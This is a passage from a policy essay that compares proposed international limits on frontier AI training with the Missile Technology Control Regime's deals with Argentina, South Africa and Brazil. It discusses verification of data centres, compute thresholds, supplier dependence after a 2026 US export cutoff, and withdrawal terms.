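Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They call detection unclear at 1,000 chips and possibly quite difficult below 100. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so once inspectors have found a site, its owner could keep the chips and replace the fast network between them with a slow one. No such technical solution was available at Falda del Carmen for the dispute over Argentina's mixer, grinder and X-ray machine. But the owner could also put the fast cables back, so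 someone would have to keep checking, and the MTCR offers no precedent for that because it has no inspectors.

Weights and training code correspond to the Condor's drawings and software. Someone who stole the drawings would still have had to build a rocket, but stolen weights run immediately on suitable chips. Washington could check the crates from Córdoba against its list and see that the guidance computers were missing, but an inspector could not tell from such a list whether an engineer had kept an extra copy of a file.

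Frontier AI know-how seems about as concentrated as know-how was in the Condor network, which employed more than 150 West European engineers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff and that the people critical to frontier development number in the hundreds. Their draft provides for interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, which began operating in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. South Africa's rocket engineers had no comparable programme, and some were soon reportedly looking for work in the Middle East.

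### Would giving up training cost money?

Chow and Sokolski argued that countries should abandon their launchers because the launchers would lose money. South Africa's launcher attracted almost no customers. Investors seem to expect frontier AI to do better. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025. But this investment reflects the profits people hope for and doesn't show that they have earned any.

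A middle power that entered the frontier AI market late would probably lose money, as Chow expected of Brazil. Brookings expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments this year, much of it for AI. The European Union's current tender for up to seven large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings also says that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

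The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington support access to useful AI applications, so that other countries would want less frontier computing of their own. This is close to Chow's idea of guaranteeing launches to countries without rockets. But Brazil and India did not build launchers mainly for profit, and a government that wants its own AI model for security reasons is unlikely to give it up just because the model would lose money.

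### A middle power joins

Suppose a middle power is about to train its own general-purpose model on 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Noetra, a Japanese national project for industrial AI, plans a cluster of that size, according to Brookings. The country is invented, and its terms of entry are inferred from what Argentina, South Africa and Brazil accepted. Suppose also that the regime uses the limits in MIRI's draft.

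An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the Rubin chips were only that fast and ran at half their peak speed, the cluster would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 hours. A three-month training run would use about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Rubin is a newer and faster chip, so the project would reach the limit even sooner, and small adjustments would not be enough for it to comply.

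| | Argentine terms | South African terms | Brazilian terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must shut | All training above the limit; it surrenders unfinished models, training code and the fast network | The same, and it demolishes the training site | Separate military AI projects |
| What it may run | Existing models on its own chips, and small training runs | Foreign companies' models, on machines they bring in | Its civilian training project |
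| What it receives | Membership, joint projects, and licences case by case | Membership, better trade status, and money for demolition | Membership, and no objection to the project |
| If access is withdrawn | It falls back on downloaded models | It has no large cluster to fall back on | It trains on until its chips are out of date |

On the terms Argentina accepted, the government would dismantle the project first and hope for benefits later. It would still have a useful civil programme. It could run open-weight models for ministries, hospitals and companies, and adapt them to its own language with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. The original cluster could have done that much training in about two hours. For the most capable closed models, the country would depend on a foreign company and that company's government.

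Events in June 2026 show what could happen next. According to RUSI, on 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

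The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it began almost at once and affected allies as well as rivals. If the United States had stopped launching Argentine satellites, those already in orbit would have kept working, whereas a hospital that relies on a closed model would lose it the day access was cut. Under a bargain like Argentina's, the country could switch to an open-weight model on its own chips, though the service would be somewhat less capable. To train models again, it would need its fast network back or a new site. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. The country would also need chip licences, quite possibly from the government that had just cut off its access.

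South African terms would leave the country worse off. In 1994 South Africa kept the right to bring in foreign launchers temporarily and fire them from its own range. The AI equivalent would be hosting data centres that foreign companies own and operate. These would bring jobs and perhaps faster service, but in a dispute their owners would switch them off too. The country would then have no large cluster of its own to run a downloaded model on.

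Brazil's terms fit AI worst, although they look the most attractive. Brazil could end the SS missiles and keep the VLS because they were separate projects, despite their shared origins. A general-purpose model has no separate weapons version to give up, since the same weights can plan a delivery route or look for weaknesses in a power company's software. A promise to avoid "offensive" AI would be about intentions and very hard to check. MIRI's draft would prohibit the training project unless the treaty's technical body granted an exemption. Trager and colleagues would let a certified country continue training, and O'Keefe would too if the country met the safety standards.

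A real middle power might still get terms like Brazil's. Japan and South Korea supply memory chips, wafers and production equipment that American companies need, which gives them far more to bargain with than Argentina had in 1991. Later entrants to the missile regime also got better terms when they already had working rockets. If governments expect an AI regime to follow the same pattern, they have a reason to finish training their models before they negotiate.

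### Dependence on suppliers

After the June cut-off, a government might understandably refuse. The policy analyst Anton Leicht has argued that middle powers should import frontier AI and strengthen their bargaining position. But he concedes in *The Moonshot* that the evidence for the opposite view is growing, because the frontier seems very important and the United States very unreliable. American policy had shifted before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a rule that sorted the world into three groups for access to chips and model weights. The new administration was already planning to repeal the rule before it took effect.

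One reply is that refusing the bargain does not end the dependence. Noetra's planned cluster uses American chips, so Washington would have leverage over Japan's project whether or not Japan joined a regime. Brazil was in the same position with its VLS launch vehicle before it joined the missile regime. In practice, most middle powers choose between depending on a foreign model and depending on foreign chips. Chips are safer because they keep working after the supplier stops selling them.

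States could also avoid relying on a single supplier. ORF Middle East recommends that they plan from the start for switching between models. Uppsala University (2026) describes a developer jointly owned by several democracies, which would have guaranteed access to its models and a say in how they were trained. In an interview that Reed summarised, Leicht suggested that middle powers supply data centres and manufacturing in exchange for models. If that failed, he thought the only true hedge would be an allied frontier project costing about $500 billion. That is far more than any of the three missile states could have considered spending.

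Washington might object to such independent arrangements. Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter saying that countries cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. But in June The Jerusalem Post reported on a possible agreement to give G7 countries broader access to advanced models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences.

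These replies answer the objection for ordinary civil uses, where open-weight models are good enough and a state can store them. The objection remains for uses that need the best model available, such as defending networks against an attacker who has that model. For those uses, the state would have to trust its sponsor, as Argentina did.

### Sponsors that keep the capability

The MTCR's leading members kept their nuclear missiles while asking Argentina to scrap a missile that had never flown. Some AI proposals would create the same inequality. A sponsor of Trager and colleagues' plan could keep training military models because the plan covers only civilian AI. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies for security reasons.

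MIRI's draft answers the objection better, since its training limit would also bind the United States and China. Those two countries would still have advantages, because only they would have a veto and the owners of closed models would keep those models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

Argentina's foreign minister, Guido Di Tella, warned of a regional arms race. This was a good answer to the charge that the bargain was unequal, because the danger existed whatever weapons the United States kept. The answer works less well for AI if the main danger comes from the most advanced models, wherever they are built. Brookings cites a South Korean government count in which the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. If the middle powers stopped but the United States and China did not, the riskiest training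 would continue.

A one-sided bargain could still have some value, because fewer developers would mean fewer places from which someone could steal weights and fewer governments tempted to relax their safety rules to catch up. But it would only address the spread of AI, as the MTCR does for missiles, and would not stop the race that worries MIRI. This is an inference, but eva b, a writer on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same difficulty, that middle powers have little or no control over whether the superpowers avoid the extinction risk. She and her co-authors propose that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. None of the three missile states tried to impose limits on Washington, so their experience offers no evidence that such a coalition would work.

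### Could either side go back on it?

Menem's decree called the end of the Condor II irreversible, and it nearly was, since Argentina still has no launcher. A state that stopped training AI could start again much sooner, because many of the methods are public and a data centre takes months to build. Regaining its old position would be harder. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the state could reproduce its abandoned model two years later with a ninth of the computation, but the leaders would be far ahead unless everyone else had stopped too.

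The proposals differ on how easy it should be to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that a member could react in time if an outsider began to catch up. That is shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months. During that time the departing state would have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and afterwards it would still face "protective actions", which could include military strikes. They say the surrender requirement goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties. It also goes beyond the MTCR. South Africa filled its casting pits with concrete to join, but no MTCR rule would require it to give up anything more if it left.

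MIRI's draft does not require suppliers to give similar notice before they cut off a model. The two sides are least equal here, since Washington cut off Fable 5 within a day, while the invented middle power would need at least four months for a new data centre. The exchange would be fairer if suppliers had to give as much notice as it takes to rebuild. The state could also dismantle its project in stages and take each step only after it received something in return. Argentina could have done this while its officers were hiding the guidance equipment, but it did not.

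A supplier could also place a copy of the model on monitored chips inside the country. The service would survive a political quarrel, but the state could leave the regime and keep the weights, the risk O'Keefe identified. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A middle power could ask for the copy and accept a switch on its own chips, but the supplier could then use the switch in a quarrel.
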